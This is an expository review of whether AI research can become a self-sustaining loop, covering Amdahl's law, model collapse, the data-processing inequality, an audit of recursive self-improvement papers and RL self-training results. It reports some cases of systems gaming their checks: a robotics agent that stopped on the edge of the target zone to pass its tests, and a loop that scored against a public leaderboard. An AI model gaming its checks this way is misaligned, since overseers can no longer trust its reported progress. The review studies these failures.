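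Full automation depends most on whether models can learn research judgement as they have learned other skills. Favaro and Clark suggest that this judgement may be "just another AI capability", which models lack for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. Nothing about gradient descent rules this out, provided there are examples to learn from. In the example above, the company could hide the results of finished experiments from a model and train it to predict which recipe had performed best. Each small run would add another example with a known result.

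Larger decisions provide much less training material. A two-year research programme is a single example, and nobody finds out how the alternatives would have gone. The optimistic view therefore depends on judgement learned from short experiments carrying over to long ones. The evidence so far is mixed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that models designed for them good enough to use, though the newest models came closer than those of a year earlier. Explaining jokes may also have been easier to learn than research judgement, because people have written about humour at length, whereas published papers leave out most failed experiments. But AI companies have private records of their own failures and could train on those.

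## The case that AI help speeds research without becoming self-sustaining

Models could do most of the work of AI development without starting a self-sustaining loop. People who hold this view usually accept that AI makes researchers much faster, but they doubt that the gains will keep compounding, because some of the work will stay slow and hold back the rest.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can be divided among them. The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 80 spent writing code, running experiments and plotting results, and 20 spent choosing the experiment and deciding whether to believe the result. If a model makes the first part ten times faster, that part takes 8 hours and the whole project takes 28, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if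 the model did the first part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so it could never go more than five times faster.

In general, if a share p of the work goes s times faster, the new time is (1 − p) + p/s of the old time. The speed-up of the whole is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − p).

| Share of the work sped up | That share 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
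|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

How much AI speeds up research depends heavily on how much of the work it can do. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote talk, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan guesses that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. AI can probably do a larger share of the work in AI research, where agents can also run and analyse experiments.

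The slow part can also grow. Anthropic reports that as its models wrote more code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck. Its staff also came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. If the extra output lengthened the slow part from 20 hours to 30, the whole project would take 38 hours, and the speed-up would fall from 3.6 times to 2.6 times.

One reply is to automate the slow part as well. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws. The company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Suppose that in our project a model takes over half of the remaining 20 hours of work and does that half ten times faster. The total is then 8 + 1 + 10 = 19 hours, which is 5.3 times faster than at the start. That is above the old limit of five, and the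 new limit is ten. Amdahl's law sets a limit only for a given division of work between people and models, and that division can change.

Very large speed-ups leave almost nothing for people to do. *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, projected that AI progress would go from twice its normal speed to as much as 100 times within a few years, counting the time it takes to train models. For research to go 100 times faster, at most one hour of work in every 100 could still take as long as it does now, even if everything else were automated and instant. Time spent waiting for experiments to finish counts toward that hour. Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models at the Allen Institute for AI, called such a speed-up very unlikely in *State of play of AI progress*, an article in his newsletter, Interconnects.

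### Help and feedback

A fivefold speed-up would still let the researcher in the example run five projects in the time that one used to take, because each needs only 20 hours of her attention. Favaro and Clark describe this kind of gain, but even a gain this large can happen once and then stop.

AI help creates feedback if faster research improves the AI, so that it helps more the next time. This feedback can fade even if the models keep improving. Suppose the first model does 80 hours of a project's work in 8 hours, and the remaining work takes 20 hours whichever model is used. If each new model does its share twice as fast as the previous one, the project takes 28 hours with the first model, then 24, 22 and 21 with the next three. The successive upgrades save 4 hours, then 2, then 1. In a self-sustaining loop, the gains would have to continue without shrinking.

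Older tools have also helped to build their own replacements. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they can run it on its own source code. If they have just changed it to produce faster programs, the result is a faster compiler. Running the new compiler on the same source code brings no further gain, so programmers need another idea to improve it again. The writer Ted Chiang has compared AI to compilers to argue that such self-improvement has limits.

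Chip-design software is a better example of lasting feedback. Engineers use it to lay out processors with billions of transistors, and the finished processors run the next version of the software faster. This has gone on for decades, and computers have improved enormously, but the loop has never run without engineers. Narayanan describes a similar pattern in programming. Since machine code, several waves of tools have each made programmers nearly ten times more productive, while the number of people employed in software has grown roughly 10,000-fold. He sees coding agents as another wave.

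AI might be different because a better language model can take on new kinds of work, which a better compiler cannot. That could include the work that held back the previous round of improvement, but it does not mean the model can take over all of that work soon. According to *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), many observers responded to Anthropic's June report by noting that agents that carry out engineers' requests are far from managing the whole effort.

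### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert named this view in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in March 2026. He thinks a runaway loop requires that models can keep producing better models, that each new model brings a bigger improvement than the last, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency as it goes on. He expects models to become central to AI development, but with enough friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

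Some of the friction arises because the automated work is narrow. An agent can adjust a training run until one error score falls, but a model with a better score isn't always more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert thinks that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. AutoML, software that searches for good architectures and training settings, caused similar excitement during his PhD from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed his job.

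Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents at once. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. A model could assign the tasks instead, but Lambert thinks it would soon run into the same problem. Similar models also tend to try similar things. Company leaders decide who gets computing power, and he doubts that they would leave billions of dollars' worth of it entirely to AI.

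Lambert argues from experience and doesn't measure any of these losses. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. This is compatible with Lambert's view, since a very good tool could double the speed once, but repeated doublings would be hard to reconcile with his view.

### Limits outside the laboratory

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. Factory owners who simply replaced their steam engines with electric generators gained little. It took 40 years to work out how to reorganise factories around electricity.

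In a 2025 guide to the essay, they argue that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design can't remove the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI. Narayanan's example is medicine, where trials of a treatment can take 10 to 15 years and require thousands of patients. Trials like these are a good reason to expect AI to affect the rest of society slowly, but they don't delay the next training run. Most of their argument therefore leaves open whether self-improvement inside an AI company could sustain itself.

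In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan argues that agents will often have to learn from their failures inside real organisations, which limits how quickly developers can improve them. Cotra asks whether skills learned from games, code and simulations might carry over instead, and he agrees that this would count against his argument. He also says he would substantially change his views if he saw a scenario she describes, in which a company lets its AI systems lead teams and move large sums of money.

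Agents' unreliability is another reason to keep people involved. If an agent succeeds on the same 70% of tasks every time, a company can let it do those tasks unsupervised, but if its failures are unpredictable, somebody has to check everything. Narayanan's group tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

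In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI research was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. By July 2026 Narayanan was calling it achievable in the laboratory, although he warned that the term covers very different things. In one version, a model might suggest changes to the architecture or data, test them automatically and keep those that work. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search" (hyperparameters are settings such as the step size). It would be much harder to replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into AI. He expects self-improvement to mostly improve speed and efficiency, which a program can measure, and to help much less with creativity, which nobody knows how to test well.

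### What published experiments have tested

If feedback is already happening, experiments should be able to detect it. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) checked how often researchers have tested for it. They searched for papers posted up to 17 October 2026 that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, and found 114 in which researchers had built and tested an improving system. In 90 of these, the researchers described their own system as recursive self-improvement. The audit separates five claims that such a paper might make.

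| Claim | Evidence it needs | Papers reporting that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better than the first | Tests that played no part in choosing the changes | 54 of 90 |
| Gains build up over rounds | Independent tests at several rounds | 27 of the 45 making the claim |
| The process works repeatedly | At least two complete reruns, independently tested | 20 of 90 |
| The system gets better at improving | Earlier and later improvers compared from the same start, with the same budget | 4 of the 26 making the claim |
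| That advantage keeps growing | A series of such comparisons | No count |

The first three claims can all be true of a system whose method of improvement never changes. Only the last two concern recursion.

A rising score is weak evidence even for the first claim. Suppose a program tries 99 useless changes and accepts each one that beats the current score on a noisy test. On average it will accept about four, and its score will rise although nothing has improved. Scoring rules can also be wrong. In one robotics study, a system kept accepting new skills that passed its tests, but it never completed the target task in 123 rounds. The agent had learned to stop exactly on the edge of the zone that counted as reaching an object. People also had to repair the surrounding software about twice for every skill the system accepted.

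Testing whether a system has become better at improving is harder, because the program it works on changes too. Two programs might both score zero, but one has a single broken line that any improver would fix, raising its score to 80, while the other needs so much work that any improver would raise its score only to 10. An improver given the first program would look eight times better. The solution is to give the earlier and later improvers the same starting program and the same budget. This is the comparison in the condition J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀)) from the first section.

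In the MetaRSI study, the original improver raised a system's score by 4.9 points, and the updated one raised an identical copy's score by 7.2. Three other studies made a full comparison of this kind, and the later improver did better in two of them. In the third, STOP, the later improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on two weaker models. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper instead compared a full run in which the agent could change how it made improvements with one in which it couldn't. This shows whether allowing such changes helps overall, but not whether a later improver beats an earlier one from the same start.

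The audit also weakens the evidence from A-Evolve-Training, which ran a model's post-training for four rounds. The system used the public leaderboard within its own loop, and its internal score reached record highs without any improvement on the outside target. Its developers don't present it as evidence of recursive self-improvement.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng used an AI assistant for the first reading of the papers, which probably overstated how thoroughly the systems had been tested. In a random sample that people checked, only 45% of the papers describing their own systems as recursive had fully independent tests of the final system, compared with 60% in the whole set. For complete reruns, the figures were 14% and 22%. The audit covers published papers that use a particular phrase, so we can learn little from it about private work at AI companies. Systems that lacked these tests might still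 pass them. Feedback has appeared in a few small experiments, but hardly anyone has tested whether it lasts.

### The premise in dispute

Believers in a self-sustaining loop and sceptics disagree about whether models will take over every essential part of AI research, including choosing problems and deciding which results to trust, tasks that no verifier can check quickly. Both sides can accept that AI help is already large and that, by Amdahl's law, the parts it doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. If 5% of the work stays as slow as it is now, research can go at most 20 times faster, however good the models become.

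## The case that a model cannot keep improving from its own output

Amdahl's law limits the speed of research but allows steady progress. Some researchers go further and argue that a model that learns mainly from its own output cannot keep improving and will probably get worse. They rely on a theorem from information theory and on experiments in which models trained on their own text degraded.

### The data-processing inequality

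Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. For two uncertain quantities U and V, it is

I(U;V) = Σ p(u,v) log₂ [p(u,v) / (p(u) p(v))],

where the sum covers every pair of values. It is zero if U and V are unrelated. If U is a fair coin toss and V always matches it, it is one bit.

Let W be a fact about the world, X some data about it, and Y anything computed from X without another look at W. The data-processing inequality is

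I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X).

In words, processing data cannot add information about the world that the data did not contain.

Suppose a ferry runs on half of all days, and a newspaper correctly reports whether it ran 90% of the time. Each report carries 0.53 bits of information about whether the ferry ran. A writer who copies the report, with a 10% chance of error, is right on 82% of days, so the copy carries 0.32 bits. A second writer who copies the first with the same error rate is right on about 76% of days, and that copy carries 0.20 bits. An editor working from the last copy could not recover the lost information without another source.

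A language model gets its information about the world from human text. If a successor is trained only on that model's output, it can contain at most as much information about the world as the first model. The same limit applies to every later model trained this way.

A model trained on unlimited text of its own would stay the same. Suppose it gives the next word a 70% chance of being "bus" and a 30% chance of being "car". In the text it generates, "bus" appears 70% of the time and "car" 30%. During training, each "bus" raises the model's internal score for "bus" in proportion to 0.3, and each "car" lowers that score in proportion to 0.7. The average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, so gradient descent leaves the model where it was.

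### A bell curve that narrows

Real training sets are finite, which makes the problem worse. Suppose we draw 100 numbers from a bell curve with a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1, fit a new bell curve to them, then discard them and repeat the process with the new curve.

The fitted variance is on average 1% too small. We don't know the true mean, so we measure distances from the mean of the 100 numbers, which is the point that makes the sum of squared distances smallest. The expected variance after t rounds is therefore 0.99ᵗ times the original.

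| Rounds | Expected variance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.007 |

Statisticians often correct this bias by dividing the total by 99 instead of 100. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that even with this correction, the variance in each run shrinks to zero. The average over many runs stays at 1 only because the variance grows a lot in a few of them. In a typical run, the variance falls by about 1% a round.

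The decline is slow if there is plenty of data. Suresh and colleagues found that the number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, so collapse would take about 10,000 times as many rounds with a million samples as with 100. In a simple model of word frequencies that they also studied, a word that occurs λ times in the original data has at least a 1 − e^(−λ/k) chance of surviving k rounds. For a word that occurs five times, that is at least 63% for 5 rounds and at least 10% for 50. A word that occurs 1,000 times is almost certain to survive 50 rounds.

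Larger samples can even stop the narrowing. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the variance doesn't shrink to zero if the generated dataset grows faster than linearly. With samples of 100, 400, 900, 1,600 and so on, the expected variance never falls below about 98% of the original. The curve doesn't become more accurate, though, because all the new numbers come from the model.

### Model collapse in language models

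In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) described how language models decline when trained on the output of earlier models, and called this model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare events. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" reports an experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. The model was first trained further on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. It then wrote a replacement dataset of the same size by continuing each 64-token passage, and each later generation was trained on the dataset written by the one before. Performance was measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is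 better. Training on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations, trained without any real articles, scored 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, the decline was minor.

One prompt was about medieval church towers. The first model continued with a muddled passage about architecture, but by the ninth generation the output was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

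The experiment is good evidence about reusing generated text indiscriminately, but weaker evidence about self-improvement, because Shumailov and colleagues did not filter the text for quality before training the next model on it. They also generated the text by searching for highly probable continuations, which favours common phrases from the start.

### From collapse to a limit on self-improvement

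*On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) is the most direct attempt to show that model collapse limits self-improvement. In the first version, from January 2026, Zenil claimed to prove that collapse is inevitable if the share of fresh real data falls towards zero. Zenil has since rewritten the paper and dropped this claim.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Let P be the true distribution of the data, Qₜ the model's distribution at round t, and αₜ the share of real data in that round's training set. If each new model matches its training data perfectly, then

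Qₜ₊₁ − P = (1 − αₜ)(Qₜ − P).

Each round therefore removes a fraction αₜ of the remaining error, where αₜ is the share of real data in that round. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error is left after 99 rounds. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The error approaches zero if the shares add up to infinity, even if each one becomes tiny.

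The current version has a narrower result. It assumes a finite set of possible outputs and a model that learns only by imitating its own output. Such a model stays the same if it trains on unlimited samples. With N samples a round, its expected diversity (the chance that two random outputs differ) is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each round, which is again a 1% loss for 100 samples. Zenil concludes that self-training should not be confused with self-improvement, because pure imitation cannot separate better outputs from worse ones.

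Zenil's remedy is "symbolic model synthesis", which means building explicit rules, such as programs or equations, and testing what they predict. For example, many rules produce the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. A model can match those four numbers without settling on a rule, but the rule "add 2" makes a prediction that could prove wrong, which is that the next number is 10. He suggests searching through possible programs and giving shorter ones more weight. But he accepts that a neural network could learn to do all this, so his current paper is not an argument against gradient-based training as such.

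In a small test, Zenil gave a search program the first 8 digits of sequences of 0s and 1s generated by 48 hidden rules. Over 14 cycles, one version added its own predictions to the evidence, while another received a true digit each time. The first then predicted 53.8% of later digits correctly, barely better than guessing, and the second 99.0%. Both versions fit all the evidence they had accepted, so checking their internal consistency would not have revealed that the first was failing. The gap is unsurprising, since only the second version received new facts.

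A separate test gives little support to the preference for short programs. Weighting programs by length gave 65.4% accuracy, while treating all matching rules equally gave 74.8%.

### The introspection threshold

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a different barrier, based on work that John von Neumann began in the late 1940s. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, but living things have evolved to become more complex. Von Neumann suggested that below a critical level of complexity, each machine builds a simpler one, while above it a machine can build one that is equally or more complex. He concluded that a self-reproducing machine needs both working machinery and a tape that describes it.

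A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can obtain its own source code and compute with it. Zhang and colleagues use this theorem to construct, on paper, a program that simulates itself and can then modify any part of its own description. They call this ability introspection and suggest that fully autonomous, sustained self-improvement may require it. In their view, current language models have only "quasi-introspection". The models show some ability to monitor their own behaviour, but there is no evidence that they have complete access to their own workings or can change them.

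The claim that current models are below the complexity threshold for sustained self-improvement is a hypothesis based on an analogy. Zhang and colleagues say that there is no agreed measure of a language model's complexity, and that Kleene's theorem alone doesn't show that current models are below the threshold. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement, but this limit applies equally to human researchers, who rely on tests instead.

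A model also may not need introspection to build a better successor. In the cycle described earlier, model A only compared training recipes and never simulated itself.

### Keeping the original data

The best-known reply to the collapse argument is that developers don't have to throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new dataset as large as the original. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on test stories rose from one model to the next. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. The larger training set doesn't fully explain this result, because models trained on a growing set of only generated stories still got worse, though more slowly.

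They also explained the difference in a simple case, fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If new data replace the old, the expected error after n rounds is n times the error after the first. If the data accumulate, the multiple is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², because the data from round i make up a fraction 1/i of the pool and add error in proportion to the square of that fraction. After 100 rounds the multiples are 100 and 1.63, and the second never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

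Accumulating data gives only partial protection. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with pictures of faces, the error rose slowly even with accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a finding by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided if the error stays within a limit, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues are concerned that adding more data stops helping.

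Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a bell curve fitted to a growing pool in which nobody can tell real samples from generated ones. If the pool starts with 100 real samples, the curve's expected variance never falls below 98% of the true value, even if everything added later is generated. If a fixed share of each new batch is real, even 1%, the fitted curve eventually converges to the true one, but convergence slows once more than half of each batch is generated and can become extremely slow as the real share approaches zero.

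Keeping the old data therefore prevents most of the damage but doesn't add knowledge by itself. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, the fit converges to the truth only because new real samples keep arriving.

### Verifiers and experiments

The data-processing inequality applies only if the successor learns about the world through the earlier model alone. Suppose a model writes two versions of a program and cannot predict which will run faster. Timing them adds one bit of information that the model did not have. If the successor trains on the faster version, its training data depend on the measured times as well as on the earlier model, so the inequality no longer limits the successor to the information in the earlier model.

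A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information, and less if it was predictable. If a model's programs pass a test 10% of the time, each result provides 0.47 bits on average. That isn't much, but a company can run millions of tests. Experiments can reveal more, and a better model may be able to choose more informative ones. When model A compared training recipes, it learned facts about training that were not in its weights.

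Verifiers can also mislead. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, note that a system can accept changes that score higher and higher while its answers become less correct by an outside measure. Using a second language model as the judge may not help if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Zenil tested 26 language models on digit sequences and found that their deviations from the reference rules were more similar within a model family (correlation of 0.47) than between families (0.29), though he calls this finding exploratory.

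### Computation without new information

Mutual information does not measure how hard it is to work something out. The number 8,051 determines its own factors, so learning that they are 83 and 97 adds no information in this sense, but it could save someone a lot of work. Similarly, the theorems of arithmetic already follow from its axioms, yet mathematicians still need to find proofs. A model that finds a proof, confirms it with a proof checker and trains on it can become better at mathematics without learning any new fact about the world.

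A model can sometimes improve without a verifier too. Suppose it answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. Training on all its answers would leave these percentages unchanged. But in 100 attempts, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common, and training only on that answer could raise its accuracy on that question from 40% to nearly 100%. This works because the correct answer was already the model's most likely one, and repeated sampling identified it. If a wrong answer were the most common, the same procedure would make the error permanent.

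### Which forms of self-improvement remain possible

| What the successor learns from | What the theory implies |
|---|---|
| Only the earlier model's unfiltered output | No new knowledge, and usually a gradual loss of variety |
| That output added to the original data | Limited losses in most settings studied, but no new knowledge |
| The earlier model's most common answers | Gains where the most common answer is right, lasting errors where it is wrong |
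| Output that passed a proof checker or test suite | Gains in whatever the verifier checks |
| Results of new experiments | No limit from the data-processing inequality |

The argument rules out sustained improvement only in the first two rows. STaR, the Darwin Gödel Machine and A-Evolve-Training don't belong in those rows because each used an outside check, which can give a loop outside information even when no people are involved.

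The argument is strongest for research judgement. If a model proposes a two-year research programme and another model trained on much the same text approves it, the approval is weak evidence that the programme will work. Only the results can show whether it does, and they may take two years to arrive.

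## What experiments show about models that train on their own output or change their own training

AI companies now routinely train models on the models' own attempts, using an outside check to avoid the limits described in the previous section. Researchers disagree about whether this training adds new abilities. Only a few experiments have let a system change the training procedure itself.

### Attempt, check, reinforce

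Suppose a model solves a problem one time in five. Ten attempts all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the model finds at least one correct answer 89% of the time. A typical batch contains two correct attempts and eight wrong ones. GRPO, the scheme from the first section that compares each attempt's score with the group's average, gives each attempt a weight:

A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

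where r is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Here the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +2 and each wrong one −0.5. Each attempt's share of the gradient step is proportional to its weight. If training raises the solve rate from one in five to one in three, the chance of a success in ten tries rises only from 89% to 98%, but the model's first answer is right much more often.

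The loop stalls on very hard problems. If the model solves a problem one time in a thousand, ten attempts will all fail 99% of the time. Every attempt then scores 0, so none scores above the mean. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that such a problem contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, even though the model may have the most to learn from it.

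### From Go to mathematics

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with random weights and learned Go by playing against itself. At each turn, a search program used the network to look ahead and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training moved the network towards the search's choices, which made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The program could check the result of each training game because the rules of Go determine the winner.

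STaR (2022) applied a similar loop to language models, using an answer key written by people. A model with 6 billion weights answered 72.5% of multiple-choice commonsense questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained to answer without reasoning. To get around the stall, the program showed the model the right answer to each question it failed and asked for reasoning that led to that answer. Without this step, accuracy was 68.8%.

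In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first showing it any worked solutions. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained on questions with known answers. A simple program rewarded correct final answers and the required format, but did not assess the quality of the reasoning. During training, the model's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its accuracy was 86.7% when the most common of 64 answers was used. Its solutions also grew much longer, and it began to recheck its work.

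### New ability or better reliability

These gains could mean that the model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish the two by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If training adds ability, the trained model should stay ahead of the original however many tries both get.

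Trained models did better when each model had a single attempt at a problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. With a 32-billion-weight model on one mathematics benchmark, the starting model led by about 9% at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because Yue and colleagues read the starting model's solutions to 25 grade-school questions that it rarely got right and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them.

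Suppose a model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time before training, and training raises A to 60% but lowers B to 0.1%. The trained model solves more problems on average with one attempt at each, but the original model solves more with many attempts because it is more likely to solve B at least once.

| Attempts per problem | Average score before training | Average score after training |
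|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 30% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found more evidence that much of the skill is present before reinforcement learning (RL). They had a 4-billion-weight model without RL write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used the RL-trained version's next token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of the time. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL-trained model's 19.3%. Forcing the model without RL to begin with the word "Alright" gave 13.2%. Still, 4% of a typical solution is about 250 tokens, so the RL-trained model contributed a good deal.

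Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, gives a proof that every gain in first-attempt success lowers the success rate on some problem. The proof assumes a fixed list of strategies, each with a fixed chance of solving each problem, so reinforcement can only shift probability from one strategy to another. If each strategy is the only one that works on some problem, making a strategy less likely lowers the success rate on that problem. The proof suggests an interesting explanation of the crossover, but its assumptions rule out learning a new strategy or getting better at an old one, and the dispute is about whether reinforcement can do either.

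One reply is that the models in such tests had not trained for long enough. In 2025 a team at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps and reported that it solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model never solved. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) then collected school-level contest problems that small open models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. The Nvidia model and others like it did poorly on them. Even solving such a problem does not necessarily show a new ability, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row.

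Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, suggest why longer training can hurt. Once a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, it would almost certainly solve it within 256. More training on that problem can't raise its score at 256 attempts, but it still makes the model's solutions less varied. In their experiment, a 7-billion-weight model went through the same training problems 20 times. Between the 5th and 20th passes, single-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the score at 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times did become solvable, but more problems dropped out of reach. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the score at 256 attempts rose above the starting model's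 on difficult benchmarks. (This requires penalising wrong attempts even when all of them fail, unlike in the formula above.)

The newest results conflict on whether training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights learned to write formal descriptions of what programs should do. Reinforcement learning raised the share of 300 problems it solved within 256 attempts from 85.7% to 96.3%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a fall from 66.7% to 63.3% at 64 attempts, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test, and concludes that training found essentially no new solutions.

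Smaller experiments help explain the disagreement. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen worked examples of two-part problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, it made no progress, although it could solve each part separately. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly found accuracy near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. By contrast, in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models that learned number puzzles then solved larger ones, including some whose solutions had unfamiliar structures.

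The choice of reward also affects how much a model learns. A 1.7-billion-weight model in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) produced a target solution about 0.5% of the time. It learned nothing when its answers were scored only as right or wrong, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. Cai and colleagues instead gave their models about 20 worked solutions a round from a teacher model. After three rounds, scores with 256 attempts per problem were 9.8 percentage points higher than the starting models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered them by 0.5 points. The extra ability came partly from the teacher, so this is not purely self-improvement.

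Overall, training on checked attempts mostly strengthens what a model can already do occasionally, and it can extend those skills when the model already has some success to build on and the reward gives credit for partial progress. This may matter a lot, because on long tasks better reliability can look very much like a new ability. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish about once in 38,000 attempts, but at 99% per step it would finish 37% of the time.

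### Models that write their own problems

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model plays two roles. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input. The system runs the program twice, rejects it if it crashes or gives inconsistent results, and records the output. As solver, the model must work out a missing piece, which may be the output, an input that would produce it, or the program. The proposer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the solver's average success rate, except that it is zero for tasks the solver always or never gets right. A task solved in two of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.75.

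Absolute Zero began with a single program that returned its input unchanged. Starting from a 7-billion-weight model specialised in code, it raised the average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although this stage of training included no mathematics problems. The best comparable model trained on human problems scored 48.6, but it started from a general version of the same network, from which Absolute Zero reached only about 46.8. "Zero data" describes only this stage, since the network had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code.

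Long runs of self-play tend to go wrong because the proposer learns to write difficult but useless problems. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied this with 3,323 mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a language whose compiler checks proofs. One copy of a model, the solver, tries to prove the statements. For each one it hasn't yet proved, a second copy, the proposer, writes a related, easier statement. Without other guidance, the proposer drifted towards long statements with parts joined by "or", which eventually made up over 80% of its output, compared with less than 10% of the original statements. The researchers therefore added a third copy, the Guide, to score each new problem for relevance and clarity.

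After 200 rounds of self-play, the 7-billion-weight model had proved more of the statements than a 671-billion-weight model proved in four attempts at each. This comparison is rather uneven, because the small model had practised on those statements through millions of attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same small model is a more useful comparison. It never solved 1,346 of the statements, and self-play solved almost 10% of those, although the self-play run was about twice as long.

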